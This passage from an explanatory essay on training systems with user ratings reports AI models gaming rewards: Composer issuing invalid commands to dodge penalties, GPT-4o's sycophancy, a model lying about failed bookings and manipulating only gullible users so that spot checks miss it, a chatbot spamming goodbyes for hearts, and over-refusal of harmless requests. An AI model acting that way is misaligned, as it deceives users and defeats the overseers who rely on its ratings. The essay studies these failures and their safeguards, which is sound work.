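| Average if refused customers give no rating | 4.44 | 4.80 |

The refusals make 20 people worse off and nobody better off, yet the average that the operator sees rises by 0.36 stars.

Removing a rating y from n ratings with average a raises the average by (a − y)/(n − 1). A dispatcher that maximises the recorded average therefore gains by refusing anyone whose predicted rating is below that average, including customers who would have given four stars. Each refusal raises the average, so more customers' predicted ratings fall below it.

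Miller and How's rule maximises the total number of stars instead, which would cause the opposite problem if refusals scored zero. Every ride would add at least one star, so an empty shuttle would pick up even people who would be happier walking. Under either rule, the operator has to assign refusals a value, which it could estimate by asking refused customers for a rating too. Cancelled requests also need a value, since a dispatcher could quote a 40-minute wait so that people cancel instead of being refused.

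A similar problem has already occurred in a commercial product, Cursor's code editor, which has an AI model called Composer that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains Composer on real users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Invalid commands therefore never earned a bad score, and Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures, much as refusals count as one or two stars in the shuttle simulation.

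Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes the right choice, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that Composer was making edits less often, so they changed the reward.

Selection can also be harmless. According to a case study by ZenML, a machine-learning software company, Cursor trained another model, which suggests code as people type, to make suggestions only when users were likely to accept them. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose by 28%. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so users lost almost nothing they wanted, unlike the 20 people at the remote stop, who wanted their ride.

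### Pleasing people at the moment they rate

People can only rate what they have noticed by the time they give the rating. Suppose a shuttle starts dropping passengers at the campus gate instead of at their building, which shortens the ride by two minutes but adds a four-minute walk. Passengers who rate the ride as they get out have experienced the shorter ride but not yet the walk.

The consequences of a chatbot's advice can take much longer to appear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April.

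OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards them.

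Adding a new reward can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.14 points lower overall. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.02 points higher, and training begins to favour flattery.

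OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report results for a version of the update trained without the thumbs data, so we don't know how much of the problem that data caused. Other parts of the update may have contributed, such as a change to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

The company's account is stronger evidence about testing. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the test's measures included thumbs ratings, so it partly measured what the model had already been trained to do well on. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused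 too much on short-term feedback.

Broader evidence also suggests that people reward answers they may later regret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to search conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for those that could give users false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

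The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was much lower when users had acted on the AI's words, for instance by sending a message it had written for them, and regretted it. Users apparently mark an answer down for its consequences only if they notice that something has gone wrong.

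These are correlations, and people who look for validation may give higher ratings in general. Sharma and colleagues didn't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

### Influencing the rater

A system can also earn good ratings by deceiving people or by changing what they do before they rate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their scenarios, and repeated three steps:

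1. The model talks to users played by another language model.
2. The simulated users give its responses a positive or negative rating.
3. Training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely and responses like the poorly rated ones less likely.

The conversations began from 128,000 different starting points in four settings:

| Setting | What users rated highly | What the model learned |
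|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Help with a booking | An apparently successful booking | To hide that the booking had failed |
| Advice on a harmful action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the model lied about failed bookings because users couldn't see the error message. In the advice setting, it made users more likely to take the harmful action.

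Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The gameable users' descriptions had portrayed them as gullible or dependent, but the effect remained when the researchers removed this clue.

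Such targeting is hard to detect. If a model misbehaves with only 2% of users, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 50 conversations includes none with those users. The model trained with 2% gameable users also scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, instead of lying to users, the trained model learned to talk them out of booking, which is harder to notice.

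The experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how many real users do. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users gameable, and they describe the advice setting as unrealistic. They didn't test real people because of the cost and the ethical problems.

A shuttle dispatcher can also influence its raters, though in fewer ways. Athey and colleagues found that Uber riders gave lower ratings when a trip took longer than the app had estimated. A system that controls both the route and the estimate could therefore earn more stars by quoting longer times. The longer quotes would help riders if the old estimates were too short, but would mislead them if the old estimates were accurate.

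### Training on real users' reactions

Two studies from Meta describe what happened when the company used feedback from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that people can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of its messages got one. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which messages would. They then trained versions of the chatbot with three different weights on this prediction, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Finally, they compared the versions on at least a million live prompts each:

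| Weight on "Love" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in "Love" reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% increase is only about 280 more hearts per million messages. The smaller increase is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%.

People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who typed "ok" or gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

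The goodbyes were probably a small part of the effect. If messages containing "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Much of the rest may have come from a more cheerful tone, which many users may really have liked.

The model predicted hearts well. Its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in live "Love" reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and the versions trained to raise those scores got more hearts. The problem was that a message could earn more hearts without being more helpful.

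In the second study, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained annotators who compared responses. They also built models to predict users' behaviour, such as whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but found these unsuitable as a direct training target:

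- Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer later.
- They often gave one at the end of a conversation, when flattery was common.
- Some kinds of conversation got far more positive reactions than others, so a model could predict reactions from the topic without judging the response.

Nie and colleagues therefore used two of these predictions only as additional scores for choosing training examples.

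Their twelfth version showed that annotators' preferences can also be an unreliable target. The reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time in conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time in conversations from internal testers. When Meta released this version, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. The researchers have since aimed to keep each new version's win rate, as judged by the reward model, below 65%, and the next three versions returned to a positive trend.

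The 65% limit is a sensible precaution, but it is based largely on one clear failure. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of success, because a lonely person who can't stop chatting counts as a good result.

In 2026, companies train models on feedback from real users but disagree about how directly to do it. Nie and colleagues consider the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question, while Cursor already uses them as a reward. In a live comparison, training on users' responses made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The difference in approach may be justified, since programmers can check code by running it, which is easier than checking relationship advice.

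### Safeguards

An obvious safeguard is to combine ratings with other signals. Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, tried this on a large Google recommendation platform. They analysed more than two million survey responses and found that satisfaction often varied widely among people who had finished the same proportion of an item. Only about 2% of users answered the surveys, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing answers and added its predictions to a reward based on engagement.

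In live tests, users had more satisfying experiences and fewer unsatisfying ones than with a system trained on engagement alone. Likes also rose and dislikes fell, although neither was an explicit target. This is good evidence that the system hadn't just learned to raise predicted survey scores. But it is still trained to raise those predictions, and with enough training it may learn to exploit errors in them.

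The additional signals also have to oppose the behaviour that the ratings encourage. Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers, using prompts designed to elicit answers that take over people's judgements or decisions. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't change the frequency of harmful responses much. Such a model would dilute the influence of thumbs ratings but wouldn't reliably counteract it.

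Another remedy is to ask users later. A shuttle operator could ask the next morning whether passengers had reached their destinations on time, although fewer would probably answer. OpenAI planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction after the GPT-4o episode, and the low ratings from users who regretted their actions suggest that this can help. Asking later won't reveal false beliefs that people still hold.

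Operators can also ask people what they value instead of how they liked one ride, as Paquette and colleagues did with dial-a-ride users. A dispatcher can't improve its score on such a survey by making today's ride pleasant, but people may misjudge how much a detour will bother them.

None of these methods reaches people who don't respond. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats positive feedback, such as copying an answer, as the result of two events, the user liking the answer and the user acting on it. The copying rate is 6% if 60% of users like an answer and 10% of those copy it, but it is also 6% if 30% like it and 20% of those copy it. To tell these cases apart, an operator needs separate evidence about who tends to respond.

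The most direct way to get this information is to check outcomes that nobody rated. Cursor can check whether an edit remains in the code. A shuttle operator can count refusals and cancellations at every stop and phone a random sample of those affected. It should sample small groups separately, because a problem that affects 2% of customers hardly changes the overall average.

Finally, an operator can limit how far the policy moves in each update, as Nie and colleagues do. Many small steps can still add up to a large change, so the operator needs fresh feedback between them. In one of Nie and colleagues' live tests, training on conversations with the latest model led to 10.6% more engagement per active user than training on conversations with older versions.

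### Expert judgement has failures too

Han and colleagues argue that user feedback is worth these difficulties because the alternative is to optimise what researchers and paid annotators think users want. Annotators follow written guidelines rather than users' own goals. There is some evidence that users' reactions reflect more than a passing mood. New users whose share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people may return to a chatbot for bad reasons as well as good ones.

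Annotators are also unreliable judges. When Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare the same responses, models trained on their choices predicted a randomly selected annotator's choice only about 60% of the time. Accuracy was 71–73% on comparisons where all three annotators agreed.

Expert-written rules can also make a system worse for users. At one point, overly cautious safety training made Meta's characters refuse harmless requests more often. The researchers corrected this in later versions, and these refusals eventually fell from more than 20% to less than 5% in tests based on real users' conversations. Minimising waiting time is a reasonable goal for an expert to choose, but it served Miller and How's customers badly when they cared about distance.

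Jackson and colleagues add that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done. This is a good argument when users can see the results for themselves. Shuttle passengers know how long they waited and how many stops the vehicle made, so a dispatcher can't easily earn five stars from them with a bad ride. But it can still earn high ratings by leaving behind the people at the remote stop.
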